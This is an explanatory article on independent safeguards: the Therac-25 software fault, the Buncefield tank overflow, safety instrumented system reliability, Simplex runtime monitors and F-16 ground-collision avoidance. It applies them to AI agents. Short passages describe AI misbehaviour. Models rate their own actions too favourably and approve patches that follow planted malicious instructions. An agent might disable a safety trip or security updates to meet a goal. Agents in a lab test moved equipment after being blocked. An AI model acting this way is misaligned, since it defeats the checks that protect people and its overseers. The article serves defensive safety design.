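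The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the program skipped the check for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds. A fault like this is hard to find by testing. If each test fell on a random pass, 100 tests would have about a 68% chance of missing it (255/256 to the 100th power). AECL's investigators could not reproduce the overdose and found the flaw only by examining the software.

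AECL fixed the bug by changing line 2 to set Class3 to the same nonzero value on every pass. That removes the overflow, but the loop still treats a skipped check as a passed one. A safer version would start each pass with `fault = yes` in line 3 and let line 5 change it to "no" only after finding the turntable in the right position. The overflow on pass 256 would then have kept the beam off for one more pass.

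### AECL's risk figures

In its March 1983 safety analysis of the machine, AECL put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and that of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10⁻⁹. It justified neither number. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis, so the figures apparently covered only failures of the computer's hardware, which the faults at Tyler and Yakima did not require.

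AECL produced a second set of figures after an overdose in July 1985 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. It could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected that a turntable microswitch had briefly failed. It changed the signals so that one faulty switch could no longer give a misleading position, and it added a software check that the turntable was moving when it should be. It told hospitals that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

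AECL had not established that a switch caused the accident, and it conceded in its report to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely, because the Hamilton accident closely resembled the one at Yakima in 1987. The claim would have been unsound even if a switch had failed. If switches and software had each caused half the risk, making the switches 100,000 times safer would have cut the total risk by only about half. Better switches also don't help on a pass when the program does not read them.

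The figure also affected how people interpreted later evidence. After a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. The hospital's physicist later cited AECL's claim as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine.

After the accidents, AECL commissioned a new analysis, which assigned every kind of software failure a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car. The figure was still useful because it meant designers would have to assume that the software will fail: if each of the eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, together they would have about two software failures a year. The new analysis also treated any combination of software faults as a single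 event, and did not count the program's checks on itself as protection.

### The hardware AECL finally added

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a system separate from the computer that would measure the turntable's position with a potentiometer, a sensor whose electrical output varies with its angle. Canada's radiation authority asked AECL for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked for an independent system in January 1986. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after four more overdoses.

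In the meantime, AECL relied on narrower remedies. The Canadian authority had asked that dose-rate malfunctions require a full reset, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or explain the danger.

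After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. It asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatments, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan, of July 1987, included the potentiometer and kept the beam off when the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. Another interlock linked the turntable to the bending magnet, so that the target and flattener had to be in place for X-ray mode. AECL also added a circuit, independent of the software, that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Previously, the program had waited for three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds.

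These devices protect against different faults. A position sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, but on its own it would not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable there was in the electron position, as the screen indicated. The danger at Tyler came from the beam, so a safeguard had to measure the beam or compare its settings with the turntable's position. The pulse circuit measured the beam, but it depended on ion chambers. The turntable had none in the field-light position, so the circuit might have detected nothing at Yakima.

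### Software checks as one layer

Looking back on these accidents after 30 years, Leveson (2017) argued in *The Therac-25* for protection in both the software and the system around it. Software can do things that a fuse cannot, such as comparing a treatment with its prescription or explaining to an operator why the beam will not start. Hardware also fails, and AECL had some reason to improve the microswitches even if they did not cause the Hamilton accident.

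*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) formally compares the Therac-25 with the Therac-20. It models the Therac-25 as a terminal, a beam and a turntable, each with a finite set of states. The safety rule is that the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. Both machines obey this rule if a nurse enters the treatment in the normal order. The researchers then allowed departures from that order, such as repeated key presses, and calculated which sets of departures each machine could tolerate without breaking the rule. The Therac-20 tolerated everything that the Therac-25 did and more. When the researchers corrected the software fault in the Therac-25 model, the two machines became equally robust.

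This is a good argument for fixing the software, but the result covers only one safety rule and deviations in the nurse's actions. The Class3 overflow was a fault inside the machine. A proof about a model can cover only the faults that the model can represent, and AECL did not know about the overflow until after the patient's overdose.

The turntable check was weak because it was part of the program it was meant to guard and ran on the same computer. It used the program's variables, so Set-Up Test could turn it off by writing a zero to one of them. The program's scheduler also determined when the check ran, and other tasks could change the shared values between steps. A second computer could have provided an independent check if it had its own position sensor and its own way to cut off the beam. Engineers in process plants quantify how much risk such a separate safeguard removes.

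### An agent that checks its own work

An AI agent that checks its own actions has the same structure. Its history corresponds to the Therac-25's shared memory, because the plan and the check both rely on it. The check also runs only if the agent gets to it, and the agent may skip it because an earlier step made it seem unnecessary, much as a zero in Class3 made the program skip the turntable check.

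Language models also tend to judge their own actions too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks that included writing code and handling email. They asked each model to rate an action either in the conversation where it had supposedly taken the action or in a new one. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation, and the effect was strongest when they had actually taken it.

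In one test, models wrote code patches and rated whether they were correct. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. In another setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. Newer models may do better, and none of these tasks involved physical equipment.

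Starting a new conversation or using a different model as the checker may reduce this bias. But unlike a code patch, which a reviewer can read in full, a valve's position has to be measured.

Moving the check out of the model can leave the same weakness in place. Suppose a gate blocks the command to open a reactor unless a file lists the reactor's pressure as below 1.1 bar. If the agent updates that file as part of its normal work, even a gate that runs reliably is only checking what the agent recorded, which may be wrong. The gate needs its own pressure sensor, and it should block the command if no reading arrives.

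## Buncefield and safety instrumented systems: a separate sensor and a separate shutdown

Unlike the Therac-25, many fuel depots and chemical plants have a sensor outside the ordinary controls that can stop the process by itself. Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hertfordshire, England, had one, but the tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 because people had left the sensor unable to work after testing it. The main official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which two British regulators, the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, published in 2011 after the criminal trials ended.

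### The overflow of Tank 912

The tank could hold 6 million litres. From 6:50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December it was receiving unleaded petrol through a pipeline from a refinery in Essex. A gauge measured the level and sent the reading to a screen in the control room. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, used the same reading.

At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. Its reading stayed the same as the petrol kept rising, so none of the three alarms could sound. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to know when to act. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack.

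The unchanging reading was itself a sign of trouble. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when the flow rose to 900. Even at the lower rate, the tank should have gained about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, in the two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. But another site controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors had no display of its flow. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the gauging software could compare a tank's intended filling with the measured change and raise an alarm if they disagreed. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

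The separate sensor, called the independent high-level switch, was above the three alarm levels. It should have sounded its own alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. At 5:37 a.m. petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof. A white cloud of vapour spread through the still air until it was about 360 metres across and reached beyond the depot. Passers-by and waiting tanker drivers saw it and alerted the staff.

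More than 250,000 litres had escaped by 6:01 a.m., when someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the pump for the firefighting water. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. Starting a fire pump is a protective action in most emergencies, but it was dangerous here because a spark could ignite the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

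### The lever and the padlock

The tank had a lid that floated on the petrol. If the lid rose too high, it would lift a weight that hung from the switch. The weight would raise a magnet, and the magnet would operate an electrical contact that started the shutdown. Filling a tank to the brim is a poor way to test such a device, so the switch had a check lever with three positions:

- Horizontal was the normal position, in which the lid could operate the switch.
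- Raising the lever moved the mechanism as the lid would have done, to test the alarm circuit.
- Lowering it tested the switch on tanks where it guarded against a low level. On Tank 912, which needed only high-level protection, the lowered position disabled the switch.

A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's lever horizontal. TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, which installed it in July 2004. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the lowered position or could fall into it.

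The test could not reveal this fault. A technician who found the lever down would raise it, hear the alarm and record a pass, even if the switch had been disabled since the previous test. Noting the lever's position on arrival would have been more informative than the result. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said it did not.

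After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than a padlock because nobody has to remember it or understand its purpose.

### Two unreliable safeguards

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August 2005. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. The site's electronic defects log did not include these failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they occurred.

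The depot had also become used to working without high-level switches. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank without a working switch until the replacement arrived on 1 July. Tank 911, which was very busy, was used without one for at least nine months.

The gauge was unreliable and the switch was inoperable. Each fault made the other sensor more important, but managers did not consider the two problems together. The sensors shared no moving parts, but they depended on the same contractor, Motherwell, and the same management, which overlooked the faults in both, a common cause that a wiring diagram would not have shown.

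Supervisors also had fewer ways to stop the petrol than some of them believed. Their screen displayed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop this pipeline, they could telephone another terminal or have someone use a manual call point on the neighbouring site, but otherwise they depended on the switch.

### From sensor to valve

The switch on Tank 912 was part of a safety instrumented system, equipment that automatically brings a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. One international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic safety equipment in general, and a second, IEC 61511, adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

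A safety instrumented system has three parts, and all three must work for it to provide protection. A sensor measures a quantity such as level or pressure. A logic solver, which can be a set of relays or a specially designed controller, compares the reading with the limit. If the reading passes the limit, a final element, usually a valve or a circuit breaker, stops the flow or cuts the power.

Plants arrange this protection in layers. A diagram in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the order in which the layers should act as a reading climbs. The ordinary controls work to keep the reading in range, then an alarm prompts the operator to act, then the safety instrumented system shuts the process down. If the reading still climbs, a mechanical device such as a relief valve acts.

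The safety instrumented system needs its own sensor to avoid a common-cause failure. A stuck gauge can cause an overflow, and it would also disable any shutdown that used its reading, just as the stuck gauge on Tank 912 disabled the tank's three alarms. The system also needs its own logic solver and valve. If an inlet valve jams open, a shutdown that relies on that valve cannot stop the flow.

An inquiry into the Texas City refinery explosion, also in 2005, had already concluded that overfill protection should be independent of routine monitoring and not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. The COMAH Competent Authority drew the same lesson from Buncefield. It also criticized the security of the gauging system because everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings, but it found no sign that this had contributed to the accident.

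### The chance that a sensor has already failed

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard is needed to prevent harm. Whether the safeguard works then depends largely on faults that have been present for some time. Some faults are obvious at once, for instance because they shut the plant down unnecessarily. The dangerous ones stay hidden until a demand occurs or someone carries out a proof test, which is a periodic check for hidden faults.

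Suppose a sensor develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. Technicians test it once a year and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the sensor has failed is close to zero. Just before the next test it is about 0.02. Demands can come at any time in between, so the average is half of that:

```
average chance of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval / 2
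                                    = 0.02 × 1 / 2
                                    = 0.01
```

The sensor would miss about one demand in 100. If a second sensor were connected so that either one could start the shutdown, there are two reasons the pair would miss more than the one in 10,000 given by multiplying 0.01 × 0.01.

The minor reason is that both sensors are most likely to have failed late in the year, so their failures tend to coincide. If the chance that each sensor has failed after t years is 0.02 × t, the chance that both have failed is (0.02 × t)², which averages 0.02²/3, or about 0.00013, over the year.

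Shared failures matter much more. Two sensors of the same model may clog with the same residue, and the same technician may calibrate both wrongly. Engineers represent this with a number called the beta factor, the fraction of failures that disable both sensors at once. With a beta factor of 10 percent:

```
shared failures:    0.10 × 0.02 × 1 / 2      = 0.0010
separate failures:  (0.90 × 0.02 × 1)² / 3   = 0.0001
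total                                        = 0.0011
```

The second sensor improves the protection about ninefold, but shared failures account for roughly 90 percent of the remaining risk. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would nearly eliminate the risk from separate failures but barely reduce the 0.0010 from shared failures. Replacing one of the two sensors with a different type, so that they share only 5 percent of their failures, would reduce the total to about 0.0006.

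These are simplified versions of the formulas in IEC 61508. *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the cross-industry group The 61508 Association, gives the full versions, which also include repair time and the failures that the equipment's own diagnostics detect. The association says that engineers typically use the most conservative beta factors without properly evaluating them. The result therefore depends mostly on the beta factor, the number for which they are likely to have the least evidence.

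### Voting between sensors

When either of two sensors can stop the plant, so can a false high reading from either one. Engineers can reduce these false trips by requiring sensors to agree, which is called voting. The table compares four arrangements of the same sensor, assuming yearly tests and a beta factor of 10 percent.

| Arrangement | What starts the shutdown | Average chance of failure on demand | Effect of one false high reading |
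|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | The only sensor | 0.010 | Needless shutdown |
| One of two | Either sensor | 0.0011 | Needless shutdown |
| Two of two | Both sensors together | About 0.02 | None |
| Two of three | Any two sensors | 0.0013 | None |

Requiring both of two sensors to agree gives worse protection than a single sensor, because a hidden failure in either one blocks the shutdown. Requiring two of three to agree costs more but performs well against both missed and false shutdowns, and technicians can take one sensor out for testing while the other two still provide protection. The standard increases the beta factor by half for this arrangement, which raises the figure from 0.0013 to about 0.0018.

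The 61508 Association works through a complete system that protects against high pressure. It has three pressure sensors with two-of-three voting, duplicate controllers, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The calculated chance of failure on demand is 0.00129. The valves contribute about 81 percent of it, the sensors 18 percent, and the controllers and their wiring modules less than 1 percent. A perfect controller, or an AI system that interpreted the readings perfectly, would therefore barely reduce the chance of failure.

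### Proof tests and bypasses

The calculations so far assume that a proof test finds every hidden failure, which few tests do. Technicians usually test a shutdown valve by closing it and timing the movement. In failure data that The 61508 Association uses, internal leaks account for about 15 percent of the failures of one type of valve. A test that only checks the movement would miss these leaks, so it covers about 85 percent of the failures. The rest accumulate until someone overhauls or replaces the valve.

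The basic calculation gives the pressure system a risk reduction factor of 777. Allowing for incomplete tests and for the larger beta factor with three-way voting lowers it to 295.

Testing more often helps with the failures that a test can find. If technicians test the single sensor monthly instead of yearly, its average chance of failure on demand falls from 0.01 to about 0.0008, slightly lower than for two sensors tested yearly. But technicians can also leave the sensor disabled after a test, as happened at Buncefield. If the sensor stays disabled until the next test after one test in 100, this adds 0.01 to its chance of failure, whether the tests are monthly or yearly. Beyond a certain point, the depot would gain more from a lever that cannot stay in the wrong position than from extra tests.

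A bypass has a similar effect, because a bypassed safeguard cannot respond to a demand. Technicians often need a bypass so that a test does not shut down the plant. If a sensor has an average failure probability of 0.01, bypassing it for 88 hours a year, or 1 percent of the time, makes it about twice as likely to fail. Tank 912 was in use for about three months of 2004 without a working switch. Even if the switch had worked perfectly for the other nine months, it could have cut the year's overflow risk by only a factor of four.

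A well-run site therefore treats a bypass as a temporary loss of protection that somebody has to authorize. The authorization expires at a set time, the control room displays the bypass, and staff either provide substitute protection or stop the hazardous operation until the bypass is removed. At Buncefield the simplest option would have been to stop filling the tank. As with lockout during maintenance, someone also has to check that everything is back in its proper position before the equipment returns to service.

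### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade protection by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The level applies to the whole chain of equipment that performs one safety function, from sensor to valve. The 61508 Association gives the failure limits at each level for safeguards that are rarely needed, and PR electronics, an instrument manufacturer, also lists the limits for those needed often.

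| Level | Average chance of failure on demand (rare demands) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

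To choose a level, engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the safeguard and then decide how often they could tolerate it. If a tank would overflow once in 10 years and the company can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years, the safeguard must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which calls for SIL 2.

The calculation covers only random hardware failures, such as a worn spring or a broken circuit. It does not cover human mistakes, such as a missing padlock or a programming error like the one that skipped the Therac-25's turntable check. Even a switch with a very low calculated failure rate would not have worked on Tank 912 with its lever down. Human mistakes have no reliable failure rate, so the standards also regulate how people specify, design, install and maintain the equipment.

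### When demands become frequent

The table has two sets of limits because the effect of a safeguard's failure depends on how often demands occur. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that when demands are rare, a safeguard can be broken for a long time without causing harm, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is broken when a demand comes. When demands are frequent or continuous, a dangerous failure can lead directly to an accident, so the relevant measure is how often the safeguard fails.

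When demands are rare, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) calculates the accident rate by multiplying the number of demands a year by the average chance of failure on demand. The single sensor in the earlier example has a 0.01 chance of failure, so one demand every 10 years would lead to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years.

That multiplication overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. With 1,000 demands a year, it would give 10 accidents a year for a sensor that fails only once in 50 years. Analog Devices, a chip manufacturer, calculates that with a demand every hour, a SIL 1 safeguard would appear to allow an accident roughly every shift. The multiplication counts every demand that a broken sensor misses as a new accident, but in practice the first accident reveals the failure, and someone repairs the sensor or shuts down the plant.

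A better estimate counts hidden failures and asks how many of them meet a demand before the next test. If failures occur at a rate λ, demands arrive at random at a rate D, and technicians test at intervals of T, then:

```
accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−D×T)) / (D×T)]
```

The part in square brackets is the fraction of hidden failures that turn into accidents. For the single sensor, with λ = 0.02 and T = 1 year, the formula gives these results:

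| Demands per year | Hidden failures that become accidents | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 37% | About 140 years |
| 10 | 90% | About 56 years |
| 100 | 99% | About 50 years |

As demands become more frequent, the accident rate approaches 0.02 a year, which is the sensor's failure rate. IEC 61508 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, considers the distinction somewhat arbitrary, and the table supports this, because the accident rate changes gradually, with no jump at one demand a year.

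In practice, a safeguard can move from one end of this table to the other without any change to its parts. Suppose an operator stops each filling of a tank by hand and misses the right moment once in 10 years. A company then installs an automatic controller that fills the tank 100 times a year and lets the high-level trip end every filling, which saves programming a separate stop. The expected time between overflows falls from about 1,000 years to about 50, but the arrangement looks safe because the trip works almost every time.

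More frequent tests would help little. With 100 demands a year, the next demand comes on average three or four days after a sensor fails, usually long before the next test. Testing monthly instead of yearly would prevent only about a tenth of the accidents, compared with more than nine tenths for the original operator. A second sensor would help more, but if the two share 10 percent of their failures, those failures alone would cause an overflow about once in 500 years, still twice as often as before.

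To restore the original level of safety with the same trip, the company would need a sensing arrangement with a dangerous failure rate of 0.001 a year, a twentieth of the present rate. Giving the controller its own sensor and a lower stopping point would usually be cheaper, and the trip would again act only when something has gone wrong. The company should also count the trips, since an increase is the first sign that the controller is relying on them.

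Practice at Buncefield had moved in this direction. The eight supervisors each used the gauge's alarms in their own way to control filling. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm and, when storage space was short, occasionally the "high-high" alarm as well, which left less room between ordinary filling levels and the independent switch. An AI agent that tries commands freely because an interlock will block the dangerous ones would likewise increase the demands on that interlock.

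### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises operators of power stations, waterworks and similar sites on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on 3 December 2025. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and language models can produce plausible but false information.

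The guidance does not rule out AI elsewhere in a plant. CISA and its partners describe predictive models that detect early signs of equipment faults, and they expect language models to work mostly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before anyone notices.

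Language models have improved since the guidance appeared, but better average performance would not by itself show that a model is reliable enough to serve as a safeguard. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard misses fewer than one demand in 1,000, the minimum requirement for SIL 3, testers would need about 3,000 realistic demands without a miss. A new version of the model could behave differently, so testers might have to repeat the whole series. A level switch and a relay have far fewer ways to fail, and engineers can examine most of them directly.

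Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the person has the same information as the AI. The supervisors at Buncefield were overseeing the process, but their screen showed a false level. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that staff learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. It also suggests adding points for human intervention based on safety thresholds or alternative sensors when AI changes the control logic.

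A second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, deals specifically with AI agents. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published it on 1 May 2026, with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom as co-authors. It concentrates on office and business computing and refers readers to the earlier guidance for industrial equipment, but several of its recommendations apply to both. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

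The agencies also recommend constraints that an agent cannot override. ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author, gives the example of an agent told to maximize a computer system's running time, which might turn off security updates because they require restarts. In a plant, an agent with a similar goal and enough access could disable a safety trip because it interrupts operation. The document also warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an old approval, like an old pressure reading, may allow an action that should be refused.

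Another recommendation is that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This works better for payments or database changes than for equipment that must keep running to be safe, such as the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island. In a plant, the safety instrumented system should be able to reach the safe state without the agent.

Neither document sets a required integrity level or has the force of law. The 2025 guidance does advise plants to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access in return. Safety controllers in particular should not be writable from the network an agent uses, because whoever can change a trip limit can also remove it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which AI agents adapted when blocked and soon moved physical equipment.

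## Runtime monitors in robots and aircraft

The high-level switch at Buncefield only had to detect when the petrol reached a fixed height. Moving machines seldom have such a simple limit. A robot cart one metre from a wall is safe if it is moving slowly, but at high speed it may already be too late to brake. A monitor for such a machine has to calculate many times a second whether the machine can still stop, while another controller drives it.

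### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a widely used design for runtime monitors, has two controllers and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller performs the task well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The baseline controller is much simpler, and engineers can verify that it brings the machine to a safe state. It may do nothing else. The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and lets it through only if the baseline controller could still bring the machine to a safe state afterwards. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

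*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the verification. This suits AI models, which developers update often. The paper also warns that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, even with a monitor in place. A poor controller would make the monitor intervene often, like a tank controller that relies on the high-level trip to end every filling.

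The designer must also decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers near the boundary of the safe region, which wears out its motors. Some designs therefore keep the baseline controller active until a separate condition is met, such as a reset by a human operator.

### Which states are recoverable

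*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

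For a cart heading straight for a wall, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance:

```
stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × b)
```

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the rate at which they slow the cart. Suppose the cart moves at 2 metres per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The cart travels 0.4 metres before braking begins and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 4.8 metres. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance in which the wall is at least one stopping distance away.

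The decision module must apply this test to the state that a command will produce. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and the cart is 1.65 metres from the wall, still moving at 2 metres per second. If the advanced controller commands the cart to hold that speed, the cart will be 1.45 metres away at the next check and will need 1.4 metres to stop, so the module allows the command. If the controller commands it to accelerate by 1 metre per second every second, the cart will be about 1.45 metres away but will need 1.52 metres, so the module rejects the command and brakes while there is still room to stop.

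The result is accurate only if the numbers in the formula are. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the cart needs 2.4 metres to stop. A module that assumes a dry floor could wait until the wall was 1.4 metres away before braking, and the cart would then hit it at about 1.4 metres per second. To prevent this, the designer can either measure the grip or assume the worst floor the cart will meet, which causes more false blocks on dry days.

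The set of states from which an aircraft can recover depends on many quantities, so a short formula is rarely enough to describe it. The monitor can instead simulate the escape manoeuvre from the state the command would produce and check that it ends safely. This method works well when the surroundings change, but prediction errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that even the baseline controller need not be verified in advance if the monitor checks its plans during operation. If the baseline controller fails to find a new safe plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. In simulations, this method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 fighters flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof assumes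 that the monitor can correctly predict what each plan will do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which continues work on this part of the problem, finds that safe switching is limited by the description of the recoverable region.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It differs from the usual practice of establishing before flight that each component is sound. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes how to apply run-time assurance to unmanned aircraft. It covers functions that have not gone through normal aerospace checks, including machine learning and off-the-shelf software. The safety monitor acts at a threshold set inside the real safety limits, so a recovery function has time to work.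 If the aircraft crosses the real limits, the run-time assurance has failed.

F3269 adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses them. It can compare independent measurements that have a known relationship. If an altimeter shows a constant height while another sensor shows a descent of 5 metres per second, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing pipeline flow with tank level in a similar way would have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

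Under the standard, an aircraft is protected only from dangers that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. A drone flying over a crowd might detect a failing motor but have no way to land safely. Better detection would not help, so the designer would have to keep the drone away from crowds.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since late 2014, with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. The system compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer, and carries out the manoeuvre when the path meets the buffer.

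In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

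The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it had a false reading of which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying inactive after a sensor failure is reasonable here because a capable pilot is normally in control.

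Avoiding interference mattered because pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Activating this late makes the system tolerable to pilots but leaves little room for errors in the map or the prediction.

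Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause three quarters of F-16 deaths. A count of saves can't confirm the estimate because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system this spring.

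### Keeping robots away from people

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. Without a fence, a scanner or camera can measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops as the person approaches. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. It is similar to stopping a cart before it hits a wall, except that the person can also move toward the robot.

The minimum distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the robot is still:

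```
minimum distance = h × (t + s) + r × t + d + c
```

- h is the person's speed toward the robot, which engineers usually take to be 1.6 metres per second.
- t is the time that the sensor and controller need to react.
- s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- r is the robot's speed toward the person.
- d is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- c is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

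The table uses illustrative figures, with an allowance of 0.2 metres in each case.

| Situation | Robot speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping time (s) | Braking distance (m) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Half speed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Full speed, slow sensing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.34 |

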